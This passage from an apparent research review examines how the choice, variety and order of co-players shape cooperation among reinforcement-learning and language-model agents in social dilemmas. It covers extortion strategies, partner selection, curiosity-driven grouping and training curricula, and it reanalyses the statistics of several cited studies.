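| No alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

The effect of training against past selves depended on both the learning rule and the game. Without the alignment term, agents became greedy in every seed, even with the buffer of past selves still in place. With the alignment term, the buffer made little difference in two games, but in Split No-Comm, agents trained without the buffer fell back to the greedy score.

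The buffer was probably not enough because past versions of a learner that is becoming greedy are mostly greedy or easy to exploit. They add variety to the mix of co-players, but few of them would reward the learner for cooperating.

The alignment term also makes this weak evidence for the staged-exposure hypothesis. It makes the update rule favour returning good treatment and punishing bad, so the designers supplied much of the reciprocity. During training, the update also uses the co-player's advantages, which an independent competitor would not normally reveal, though the finished agent does not need them. The method did not transfer easily either. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, all three training runs broke down and produced malformed text.

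### From extortion to cooperation

Research on extortion provides the best evidence that co-players can make ordinary learners cooperative. An extorter rewards its co-player just enough to make cooperation worthwhile, and keeps most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such policies for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2012.

In one example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extorter's chance of cooperating depends on the previous round. It is 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if only the extorter did, 7/26 if only the co-player did, and zero if neither did. If the co-player always defects, both soon defect permanently and the co-player earns 1 a round. If it always cooperates, it earns about 1.9 a round and the extorter earns about 3.7. A co-player that cares only about its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate, even though the extorter earns about twice as much.

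When two of these extorters meet, neither cooperates again once both have defected, and each earns 1. Either could raise its score to 1.9 by always cooperating. Each extorter thus gives the other the same incentive to cooperate that it would give any learner, and both gain by becoming more cooperative.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of agents. Naive learners updated their policies after each batch of games and remembered only the current game. Learning-aware agents had a memory that covered many games, so they could see how their behaviour changed the naive learners. The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive ones, even if they started out always defecting. When two extorters then trained against each other, they became cooperative.

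Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while groups with only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in an unmixed group never see others learn in response to them, so they cannot discover that their own behaviour could make a co-player more cooperative.

### Random strategies as training co-players

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed the division into naive and learning-aware agents. Their learners were small recurrent networks that played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, each maximizing only its own reward. Each learner played half of its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. The strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible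 outcome of the previous round. The learner was not told which type of co-player it faced.

Learners in this mixed pool came to cooperate with one another across ten random seeds and with two learning algorithms. One was a standard method. The other trains a network to predict how a game will unfold, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours the actions that lead to higher returns.

The learner should defect against most of the random strategies, so they did not simply teach cooperation by example. The payoffs were 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector. Consider a simplified strategy that cooperates with probability x after the learner cooperates and y after it defects. Always cooperating earns 2x − 1 a round, and always defecting earns 2y. Always cooperating is therefore better only if x exceeds y by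 more than 1/2, which happens one time in eight when both are random.

Weis and colleagues trained agents in separate stages to see how cooperation arises anyway.

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to work out its co-player's strategy during an episode and to move to the best response, with no change to the network's weights.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. The frozen agent adapted to whatever treatment it received, so the new one could lead it into cooperating on unfair terms.
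3. They trained two of the extorters against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other within an episode, and the weight updates then reinforced this until both were cooperative.

In the mixed pool, the same agents can go through all of these stages. The fixed strategies force a learner to stay adaptable, its adaptability gives other learners a reason to extort it, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. Fixed strategies and other learners are both present throughout, so the developer does not have to arrange the stages.

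Two further experiments support this explanation. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies and let learners meet only each other, the learners ended in mutual defection. The kind of co-player clearly mattered, even though training was ordinary and self-interested, with no term for the co-player's reward. The other experiment kept the same mix of co-players but told the learner which kind it faced, by giving it each fixed strategy's probabilities or marking the co-player as another learner. This also ended in mutual defection. A learner that knows it faces another learner can keep a separate policy for learners, and that policy need not respond to what the co-player does. The same set of co-players therefore produced cooperation or defection depending on what the learner knew about them.

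The third stage was less reliable with the standard algorithm. The extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but with some seeds they later went back to defecting.

The resulting agents cooperate only with some co-players. Partway through training, they began episodes with other learners by trying to extort them, and they defected heavily once they recognised a fixed strategy that did not resemble tit-for-tat, such as unconditional cooperation. They had learned to cooperate with co-players that could punish defection, as expected from their incentives.

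Ordinary training worked with Weis and colleagues' random strategies as co-players, but not with Piche and colleagues' buffer of past selves. The random strategies differed so much that a learner had to find out which one it faced. Past selves may not have differed enough to require this. But the experiments also used different models and games of different lengths, so the choice of co-players may not explain the whole difference in results.

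### Beyond the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma

Weis and colleagues tested their method only in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues also tried their related method in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of the river-cleaning game. Players earn a point for each apple they pick. Apples grow faster when the river is clean, but cleaning earns no points. Each player can also use a beam to freeze the other temporarily.

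The results resembled those in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more than their share of the cleaning. After training in a mixed group, the learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more fairly among themselves and froze each other less often. So the mechanism works in at least one game where cooperation takes many coordinated steps. However, these agents needed a special learning rule, and the experiment used only five seeds.

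Punishment is less useful when coordination is the main difficulty. Morri and colleagues paired a PPO learner with their switching agent in CleanUp-lite, and the average total score was 16. It was 14 for two PPO learners and 18 for a PPO learner paired with an agent that always used its cooperative policy. These differences are small relative to the variation between the five runs. The PPO learner cleaned more with the switching agent, but the switching agent tried to freeze its co-player much more often than the cooperative agent did when playing a copy of itself.

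Larger groups pose another problem. With two players, each knows who defected and can aim its response at that player. If one of five players leaves the river dirty, a player that stops cleaning in protest punishes everybody. Players can instead refuse to play with defectors or rely on reputation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), an agent trained with frozen co-players that decided whom to help by reputation, and it learned to do the same. Reputation extends reciprocity to players who have not dealt with each other before, but the designers again supplied the reciprocating co-players.

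McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, studied larger groups whose members differed in their regard for others. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time for each episode. Each agent had a preferred split of rewards, which they expressed as an angle. The angle for an actual outcome is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

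A preferred angle of 0° represents a preference for the agent getting all the reward, 45° for an equal split, and 90° for all the reward going to the others. Training maximized the agent's own reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between the actual and preferred angles.

In Cleanup, the five-player river game, agents had to keep the river clean. In HarvestPatch, apples grew in patches, and a patch permanently died once an agent took its last apple. The table shows total reward and an equality score, where 1 means all agents received the same amount.

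| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Uniformly altruistic populations had the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, but most of it went to a few agents. Because the agents wanted others to have the apples, most held back or did work that earned no reward, and a few specialised in collecting. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's reward, which was higher in varied populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

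This does not establish that variety caused the improvement, because the uniform and varied populations also differed in how much their members cared about others. The uniform populations had angles of 0°, 45° or 90°, while the varied ones had average angles between 15° and 75°. The two kinds can be compared at the same average only at 45°, where their totals were close. The largest gain was in Cleanup at an average of 75°, where there was no uniform population for comparison.

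The experiment also shows how much an agent's own reward matters when its co-players are held constant. Within one varied population, all the agents drew their co-players from the same set of 30, but those with higher angles cleaned more of the river and, in HarvestPatch, more often left the last apple in a patch alone. They behaved differently despite nearly the same exposure because McKee and colleagues had given them different preferences.

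## Learning to approach, avoid or leave other agents

Avoidance and defection both end cooperation, but they affect the other player differently. Suppose that either player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can decline to play, in which case both earn 2, and that the other payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0. If either declines, the pair earns 4 in total, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. Against a defector, declining is also better than defecting (2 rather than 1). An agent that always declines leaves a cooperator with 2, whereas a defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0.

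An agent's distance from others does not by itself show why it keeps away. In McKee and colleagues' apple-harvesting game, agents with more regard for others kept farther from them. An agent can also withdraw without moving, by leaving the work to a teammate. Researchers who measure avoidance therefore need a baseline, such as the distance between agents that move at random.

### Agents raised with and without company

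*Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021) varied whether agents met any others at all during training. The simulated animals had bodies modelled on newborn birds, saw through a camera on the head, and started with random network weights. Ten trained together for 1,200 episodes on a fenced field 21 metres across, and another ten trained on the same field without groupmates. Lee and colleagues then froze the networks and tested the agents together for 30 episodes.

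The measure of grouping was the average distance to the nearest neighbour divided by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. A value near 0 means the agents cluster, and a value of 1 means they are no closer together than they would be by chance.

| Agents | Nearest-neighbour index |
|---|---|
| Raised together | 0.40 |
| Untrained, moving at random | 0.96 |
| Raised alone | 1.19 |

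The agents raised alone mostly ignored the others. Their index was slightly above 1, which might reflect mild avoidance or a different way of moving around the field.

This is a kind effect in its simplest form, since the two sets of agents had the same networks and reward. The statistical tests compared test episodes from one set of ten agents per condition, so they don't show how much a second set would differ. But grouping did reappear when Lee and colleagues changed the network size and camera resolution.

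### What curiosity contributes

The reward had no term for other agents. Each agent had a second network that predicted what the agent would see after its next action. The agent received more reward when this prediction was wrong, and a small penalty for moving. Groupmates were the least predictable things on the field, so staying near them increased the reward. Agents grouped when the weight on this curiosity reward was 0.1 or 1, but at 0.01 they were no closer together than random agents.

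A curious agent should lose interest in its companions once it can predict them. Lee and colleagues agree, but say that the preference for companions depends on a learning window, like the short period after hatching when a young bird becomes attached to whatever it sees. In their experiments, the window closed because they switched learning off before the test. An agent that kept learning would keep looking for surprises, perhaps away from its companions.

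Agents can also become attached to an object that has no goals and no policy for responding to others. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues raised each agent alone with one object that moved at random. At test, these agents spent more time near that object than near one of a different colour or shape.

Curiosity doesn't always draw agents together, either. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) placed two agents on a circle where each could sense only whether it was touching something, which could be the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that followed the other agent at a set distance and gave it no signal. Curiosity alone produced no preference for the other agent. The agents came to prefer interacting when they also earned rewards for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced. Companions may have stood out more in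 Lee and colleagues' visual environment than they could through a single touch signal. Fernando and colleagues also found that rewards for mutual influence can help agents cooperate in tasks where only one of the two earns an outside reward for what the other does. With such rewards, though, the designers have built in the interest in others, so it no longer has to come from exposure.

### Whether preferring one's own group is cooperation

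*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) copied an experiment on zebrafish, using artificial fish trained with a similar curiosity reward. The real fish had come to prefer the colouring of the fish they grew up with, whatever their own. The researchers raised four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate tanks for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. They then froze the networks and gave each fish 1,000 trials in a tank with an orange shoal on one side and a blue shoal on the other.

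The fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, where chance would give 50%. Five spent more than 90% of their time there, and the other three between 55% and 63%. All eight had the same network design and learning rule, so the differences came from their random starting weights and what happened to each in its tank. When McGraw and colleagues put all eight in one tank, the fish separated by colour.

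None of this is cooperation in the sense of the five claims, because the fish had nothing to give or withhold and none could gain at another's expense. A preference for familiar company could help cooperation begin, because agents that stay together meet repeatedly, which makes reciprocity worthwhile. It could also hinder cooperation with strangers, since these fish learned to spend their time away from the unfamiliar group. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Koster, Duenez-Guzman and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports group bias in agents that start without any built-in tendency towards it. Exposing an agent to only one sort of co-player may therefore produce an unintended bias.

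### Choosing a co-player

Agents face a different problem when they have something to lose and can choose whom they play. Researchers call this choice partner selection, although the partners do not share a reward. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied it in a population of self-interested learners playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. At the start of each round, every agent saw all the others' last moves and chose one agent to play, which could not refuse. The two then played the game once, each knowing the other's previous move.

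With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. With choice, they went through four phases.

1. At first they chose badly, so cooperating brought no future benefit and nearly all of them defected.
2. From about episode 2,500, they learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, and mostly exploited them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents played tit-for-tat, and exploitation fell because a co-player with a cooperative record might now retaliate.
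4. After about 15,000 episodes, most interactions ended in mutual cooperation.

Partner choice initially helped exploiters by leading them to their victims. It supported cooperation only once enough of the attractive co-players could retaliate. An agent that punished a defector then had a defection on its own record, which made it less likely to attract the next co-player. In the third phase, unconditional cooperators earned the most because tit-for-tat players protected them and took on this disadvantage.

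### Leaving without knowing who comes next

These agents could check a stranger's last move, but those in *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) could not. Twenty agents played 20 rounds per episode with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either member of a pair could leave, and everyone without a co-player then entered a random draw for a new one. Agents learned one rule for the first round with a new co-player, another for all later rounds, and rules for when to leave.

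Within 100 episodes, the agents learned to defect against strangers, and they kept doing so. Next they learned to leave co-players who defected in later rounds. Cooperation in later rounds became the norm only after that, between about 100,000 and 1 million episodes, and reached about 75% by 5 million episodes. Under random matching, agents quickly learned to defect throughout.

The opening defection discourages agents from exploiting one stranger after another. If everyone cooperated with strangers, an agent could defect, leave and do the same to the next stranger, who wouldn't know what it had done. It would earn 5 a round instead of 3. An opening round of mutual defection, which the literature calls a hazing period, lowers an agent's payoff each time it starts again with a new partner.

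One such round is barely enough at these payoffs. Suppose everyone else defects in the first round with a new partner and cooperates from the second. An agent that stays earns 1 and then 3 a round. An agent that repeatedly defects twice and leaves earns 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on, which also averages 3. Leaving becomes the worse choice once cooperators have settled into pairs, because most of the agents in the draw are then defectors.

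An agent in its second round with a co-player willing to cooperate, and with 19 rounds left to play, earns 57 by staying and cooperating. If it defects and leaves, it earns 5 immediately and then 2 + 4q from each of nine two-round encounters, where q is the chance that a new co-player cooperates in the second round. Leaving is better only if q is above 94%. In the run that Russell and colleagues examined most closely, the cooperators had all paired up by episode 5 million, and the remaining defectors could exploit only one another.

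Two strict tit-for-tat players would copy a first defection forever, so a pair needs at least one member that cooperates anyway. The final population contained many unconditional cooperators as well as tit-for-tat players. It also contained agents that, in the first round, stayed with a co-player who had defected and left one who had cooperated. Such an agent earns a payoff of 5 by defecting against a stranger who cooperates, then leaves before the stranger can respond.

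The result was weaker when agents could learn a third rule, for the third round onwards. These agents mostly defected for two rounds before cooperating, and mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after 10 million episodes. In either version, a single-round test with a held-out co-player would show the agent defecting. By Lerer and Peysakhovich's criteria, these agents are provokable and forgiving but not nice.

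### Networks and information about opponents

In many settings, agents can neither choose their co-players freely nor meet everyone. A network then determines which co-players each agent can meet and how often. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 learners on networks. Each learner played a Prisoner's Dilemma only with its neighbours, who were drawn at random, and knew nothing about them except their last move. The study used 100 networks of each of three types, which differed in how the links were distributed.

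Defection spread furthest in dense networks and in those with short paths, meaning few links between the average pair of agents. In networks with links placed at random, an average path shorter than 2.5 links led to mutual defection in over 80% of interactions, with one exception. In networks built around a few well-connected agents, mutual defection never exceeded 60% when the average path was longer than 3 links.

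Son and colleagues give two reasons. An agent with few neighbours soon meets the same one again, and that neighbour can retaliate if the agent defected, while an agent with many neighbours usually meets a different one next. Short paths also let defection spread quickly between neighbourhoods. Rewiring the third type of network shortened its paths without changing the average number of neighbours, and defection still increased, which supports the second reason.

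In a second experiment, every agent could choose among all the others. Son and colleagues varied how many past moves an agent could see (1, 5 or 10) and whether it could also see who the other agent was. With one past move and no identities, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds. Adding identities reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. With 5 or 10 past moves, it stayed above 50% even when agents could see identities.

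Identities help exploiters because a defector needs to find only one victim and learn to defect against it, while a popular cooperator has to learn separately to retaliate against each agent that exploits it. The learners trained by Weis and colleagues also stopped cooperating when they were told what kind of co-player they faced.

Longer records also had a drawback, because defectors could use them to tell unconditional cooperators, who have almost no past defections, from tit-for-tat players, who have some. When one victim began to retaliate, the defectors moved on to another. Without identities, cooperation reached about the same level as with a single past move, but took roughly twice as long to get there.

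### When leaving disciplines defectors

The argument for letting agents leave is that defectors then lose their partners. *Principles of cooperation across systems* describes a rule called Walk Away, "stay if things are good, otherwise leave", that can let cooperation take over a population of defectors. But the review of earlier research in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that either cooperators or defectors may benefit, depending on the structure of the population and the rules for choosing and refusing partners.

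*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether being able to leave a partner increases cooperation. The study simulated populations of 100 agents with and without the option to leave. Successful strategies multiplied and occasionally mutated, and agents did not know a stranger's history. Averaged over a wide range of payoffs and expected game lengths, cooperation was 42% higher with the option to leave, and it was not lower for any combination of payoffs and game length. Graser and colleagues note that the exact figure depends on the range chosen. The strategies also evolved by selection and were not learned by individual agents.

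Their analysis also shows when leaving is a weak punishment. Suppose an agent loses 1 by cooperating and gives its co-player 3, and each pair has a 20% chance of breaking up after any round for unrelated reasons. Everyone defects in the first round and then cooperates. If cooperators respond to a later defection by defecting for good, a lone defector earns an average of 0.48 a round, because it stays with a co-player that gives it nothing. If they respond by leaving, the defector earns 1.33, because it can exploit a new co-player after each departure. Cooperators earn 1.60 in both cases, so the defector still does worse than they do, but by much less when they leave.

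The comparison reverses when defectors are common. Cooperators who leave end up with one another, and the defectors who return to the draw mostly meet other defectors. This second effect is stronger when benefits are high enough and games are long enough. Leaving also helps a population escape universal defection. If the population is taken over by agents that defect and then leave, a newcomer can spread by staying and then cooperating with anyone else who stayed.

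When an agent leaves a defector for a safe payoff rather than a new co-player, it does not pass the defector on to another agent. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) found that a small incentive to opt out was enough to produce almost full cooperation in repeated games with this option.

Leaving a defector is worthwhile only if the next co-player is likely to be better, which requires variety. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, proved this for simple learners that cooperate with a fixed probability, whatever the other did, and change that probability only between episodes. Let b be what an agent gains from a cooperative co-player and c what it gains by defecting. If pairs stay together only after mutual cooperation, the advantage of cooperating over a two-round episode is

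b × (variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population) − 2c

With b = 20 and c = 1, if half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and half 10%, the variance is 0.16 and the advantage is 1.2, so learning increases cooperation. If every agent cooperates 50% of the time, the variance is 0 and the advantage is −2, so learning reduces cooperation. Average cooperation is 50% in both populations, but only in the first can an agent gain by keeping a cooperative co-player instead of taking a random replacement. If pairs always stay together or always separate, these learners end up defecting regardless of the variance. Even the first population does not reach full cooperation, because its members become more alike as they learn and the advantage falls to zero.

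## Whether the order of exposure matters

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose which co-players an agent met but did not vary the order. Experiments that did train agents in stages usually lacked a proper comparison. Weis and colleagues trained their extorters in three steps but had no group that took the steps in another order. Brennan and colleagues compared two orders, but their phases had unequal lengths.

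### What an order test has to hold constant

Order makes no difference to some learners. Suppose an agent estimates how often others cooperate by playing 100 rounds with a co-player that always cooperates and 100 with one that never does. If the agent gives every round equal weight, its final estimate is 50% in either order. If it instead moves its estimate 5% of the way towards each new observation, everything it learned before the last 100 rounds keeps a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Its final estimate is then about 1% if it met the cooperator first and 99% if it met the defector first.

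In the second case the order matters, but only because training with the last co-player has erased what the agent learned from the first. A developer could get the same agent by skipping the first phase. Staged exposure is useful only if early co-players still influence the agent after it has met others. This can happen when they change what the agent tries later. For example, an agent that has learned to defect against defectors may cooperate so rarely with a later tit-for-tat player that it never discovers that cooperation earns more reward.

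To separate a lasting effect of the sequence from the effect of the last phase, researchers can give every group the same last phase.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators first | Reciprocators | Defectors | Both, mixed |
| Defectors first | Defectors | Reciprocators | Both, mixed |
| Mixed throughout | Both, mixed | Both, mixed | Both, mixed |

All three groups meet the same co-players for the same total time. If the reciprocators-first and defectors-first groups still differ at the end, the cause is the order of the first two phases. Researchers need the mixed group, which has no set sequence, to tell whether one order helped or the other did harm.

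Researchers should also freeze all the agents and test them with the same held-out co-players, because a score earned with a training co-player depends on that co-player as well as on the learner. In a social dilemma, they should record both players' rewards.

Chance differences between training runs can easily hide an order effect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and each group has n runs, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To pass the usual test of significance, the difference has to reach about 1.5σ with five runs per group, or about 0.5σ with 30.

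### Experiments with people

Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, provide a good model for the later parts of such a test. They randomly assigned 96 people to repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that either favoured cooperation or made it unsustainable. Both groups played about 50 rounds with a series of co-players, and those in the less rewarding games started with more money so that a difference in earnings could not explain the results. Everyone then played the same one-off games. When dividing money with a recipient who had no say, people from the cooperative games gave away 22.7% and the others 9.5%. When Peysakhovich and Rand repeated this part online with recipients who had not taken part in the earlier games, the two groups gave 27.4% and 16.5%. The experiment compares two kinds of experience and does not test order.

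Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018), in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tested both orders. Participants played one set of games that were likely to continue after each round and another set that were likely to end. They typically cooperated in the long games and defected in the short ones, whichever came first. Those who played the long games first cooperated more at the start of the short games, but this soon faded. Those who played the short games first cooperated at a high rate as soon as the long games began.

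Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found a more durable effect. People who first played games that support cooperation cooperated more in later games where it is difficult to sustain, and kept doing so for a long time. The two studies used different games, so the incentives in the later games may determine how long early habits last. Like the comparison with child development, these results are only weak evidence about networks that start with random weights.

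### Partners of rising and falling skill

Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the same partners in two opposite orders. They trained two agents together in Overcooked for 10,000 episodes and saved copies of one after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 episodes, to serve as partners of low, medium and high skill. New learners then trained for 10,000 episodes, a third of them with each frozen partner, some in order of increasing skill and others in order of decreasing skill. They ran each order five times.

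Teams in the order of rising skill earned more at first, but those in the order of falling skill overtook them two thirds of the way through training and finished ahead. Bhati and colleagues were somewhat surprised, since a curriculum for a competitive game usually moves from weak opponents to strong ones. They concluded that the falling order was better.

The last partner could account for this result, as Bhati and colleagues themselves suggest. They also trained learners with a single partner throughout, and the team reward was highest with the low-skilled partner and lowest with the high-skilled one. The rising order began with the low-skilled partner and the falling order ended with it, and each was ahead during that phase. The falling order could therefore have finished ahead even if the learner's earlier partners had no effect.

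Surprisingly, the least skilled partner brought the highest reward. Perhaps partners that had trained for longer had adapted more closely to the agent they trained with, which made them harder for a newcomer to work with. Bhati and colleagues also report that learners paired only with the low-skilled partner earned almost no individual reward, and conclude that these learners had become lazy. The low reward does not prove this, because agents earned individual reward by delivering soup, and a learner that filled the pots but left the deliveries to its partner would also have scored zero.

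By the end, teams earned the most when the learner had trained with only the low-skilled or only the medium-skilled partner, rather than with either sequence of partners. The learner trained with only the medium-skilled partner also delivered the most soup itself.

The study reports only rewards earned during training, when the two groups had different partners. To test whether order matters, the researchers could freeze the finished learners and pair all of them with the same new partners. They could also compare the order low, high, medium with high, low, medium, so that both groups finished with the same partner. Even then, the result would concern only skill in a common-interest game.

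### A planned sequence of games for language models

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested whether the order of exposure matters in a social dilemma. The target was a ten-round public goods game played by groups of four language models from different developers, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot, which grows by 60% and is split equally. Each contributed token therefore returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 1.6 to the group. Players can then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent takes 3 from the punished player.

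The planned curriculum started with a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma for two players, followed by a four-player version and then a short public goods game without punishment. After each game, a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1) read the record and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which the players received in their instructions for later games. A second condition used the same games in random order, a third used only the short public goods game, and a fourth had no earlier games. The planned curriculum had 29 trials, and the other conditions had 30 each.

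| Condition | Average payoff in the target game | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier games | 211.7 | 22.7 |
| One earlier game | 199.0 | 52.8 |
| Scrambled order | 182.0 | 39.8 |
| Planned order | 153.6 | 40.1 |

The planned order did worse than the scrambled one by 28.4 tokens, although it had seemed sensible. The standard error of this difference is √(40.1²/29 + 39.8²/30), or about 10.4, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance alone. The planned order itself appears to have hurt performance.

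However, the two groups may not have received the same number of lessons before the target game. In at least one scrambled trial, the target game came third instead of last, so at most two lessons came before it. If it was equally likely to take any of the four positions, scrambled groups had an average of 1.5 lessons before it, while planned groups always had three. The average payoff falls steadily as the number of lessons rises from none to one, 1.5 and three. A straight line from 211.7 with no lessons to 153.6 with three gives 182.7 at 1.5, almost exactly the scrambled result, so the number of lessons could explain the entire gap.

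The harm came from the content of the lessons, not from the games themselves. When Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the planned sequence with neutral lessons, such as advice to consider the options carefully, the average payoff rose to 251.1. One of the original lessons, written after the four-player Prisoner's Dilemma, recommended defecting from the first round, which is reasonable in a three-round game but poor advice for a ten-round game with punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou classified 62% of the players' reasoning under the original lessons as "learned pessimism", compared with under 5% under the neutral ones.

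Pessimism about cooperation cannot fully explain the low payoff. If nobody contributed or punished, each player would keep 20 tokens a round and finish with 200. Contributions can only raise the group's average above that. Groups in the planned order averaged 153.6, so punishment must have removed at least 46 tokens per player. Each token spent on punishment removes four, one from the punisher and three from the target, so players spent an average of at least 11.6 tokens each on punishment.

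Payoff is therefore a poor measure of cooperation in this game. In a separate experiment, Madmoun and Lahlou let players exchange one-word messages before contributing. Contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the available tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. The groups without messages seem to have played under the same conditions as the groups in the table that had played no earlier games, yet they earned 27 tokens less on average. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between the planned and scrambled orders.

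The reported cooperation rates don't help either. Madmoun and Lahlou give a rate of 0% for the planned order with both the original and the neutral lessons, but the groups with neutral lessons had an average payoff of 251.1. Without contributions, the average could not exceed 200, so these groups must have contributed at least 8.5 tokens per player per round. The 0% must refer to something narrower than contributions in general, or be a mistake.

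The models' weights also stayed fixed. The lessons were the only link Madmoun and Lahlou describe between one game and the next, so the study tests a sequence of instructions rather than training experiences. The planned order began with games so short that defecting is the rational choice. Madmoun and Lahlou note that an order beginning with coordination games might have given a different result, but they did not test one.

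### Populations that grow

Developers have also varied the number of co-players over time. In *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020) wanted to train large groups, which was difficult because each agent's reward depended on so many others. They first trained a few agents, then doubled their number by copying them and trained again.

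One of their games has sheep that eat grass and wolves that eat sheep. Training began with 3 sheep and 2 wolves for 100,000 episodes, then continued with 6 and 4, 12 and 8, and 24 and 16, for 50,000 episodes each. In the full method, several sets of agents trained in parallel. At each doubling, the algorithm combined agents from different sets and kept the combinations that did best in the larger group. This was meant to favour agents that adapt well to larger groups over those that excel only in small ones.

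In the largest game, sheep trained by the full method earned ten times as much as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. Doubling the group without selection worked about as well as training from scratch for 6 sheep and 4 wolves, but clearly better for the two larger groups. In another game, where two teams competed for resources, agents trained from scratch with a standard algorithm mostly stayed in their own areas and rarely helped or attacked anyone. Agents trained in growing groups learned to gather for protection. Starting with a few co-players thus seems to have affected whether agents learned to interact with others at all.

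The comparison does not isolate order, because Long and colleagues gave the agents trained from scratch the same number of episodes but only in the full-sized group. Training agents on all four group sizes in random order would show whether gradually increasing the size helped or whether some experience of small groups was enough. The skills also included hunting sheep more effectively, so better training did not make the agents more cooperative in general.

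### Sequences that adapt to the learner

In more recent methods, an algorithm chooses each new co-player based on the learner's current weaknesses. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) alternates between creating a partner that the learner handles poorly and training the learner with all the partners created so far.

To find such a partner, they use regret, which is the difference between what the best possible co-player would earn with this partner and what the learner earns with it:

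regret = V(partner, best response) − V(partner, learner)

A low score alone would be a bad guide, because some partners score poorly with everyone. Regret is high only when another agent could do better with the same partner. But regret can still reward a partner for being obstructive, as in a small game from the paper.

| Learner's action | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
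| B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner plays X, the team earns 5 whatever the learner does, so regret is zero. If the partner plays Y, the best response earns 1, and a learner that chooses A with probability p earns p on average, so its regret is 1 − p. A partner that maximizes regret will therefore choose Y, although the team would earn much more with X.

Wang and colleagues correct this by adding λ times the reward the partner could earn with its best response. The partner then scores 5λ for playing X and 1 − p + λ for playing Y. X scores higher whenever λ is above (1 − p)/4, so any λ above 0.25 removes the problem in this game. In longer games, a partner could still behave well in familiar situations and obstruct the learner everywhere else. ROTATE therefore applies the same rule from every situation the partner reaches in training, whether it is playing with the learner or with the best response.

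Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods in five Overcooked kitchens and a game in which two agents gather apples. Each method had the same amount of training and was tested with 9 to 13 held-out partners per task. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. In the Cramped Room kitchen, for example, it averaged 175, compared with 145 for CoMeDi and 129 for fictitious co-play. The exception was a kitchen where each player can cook and serve alone.

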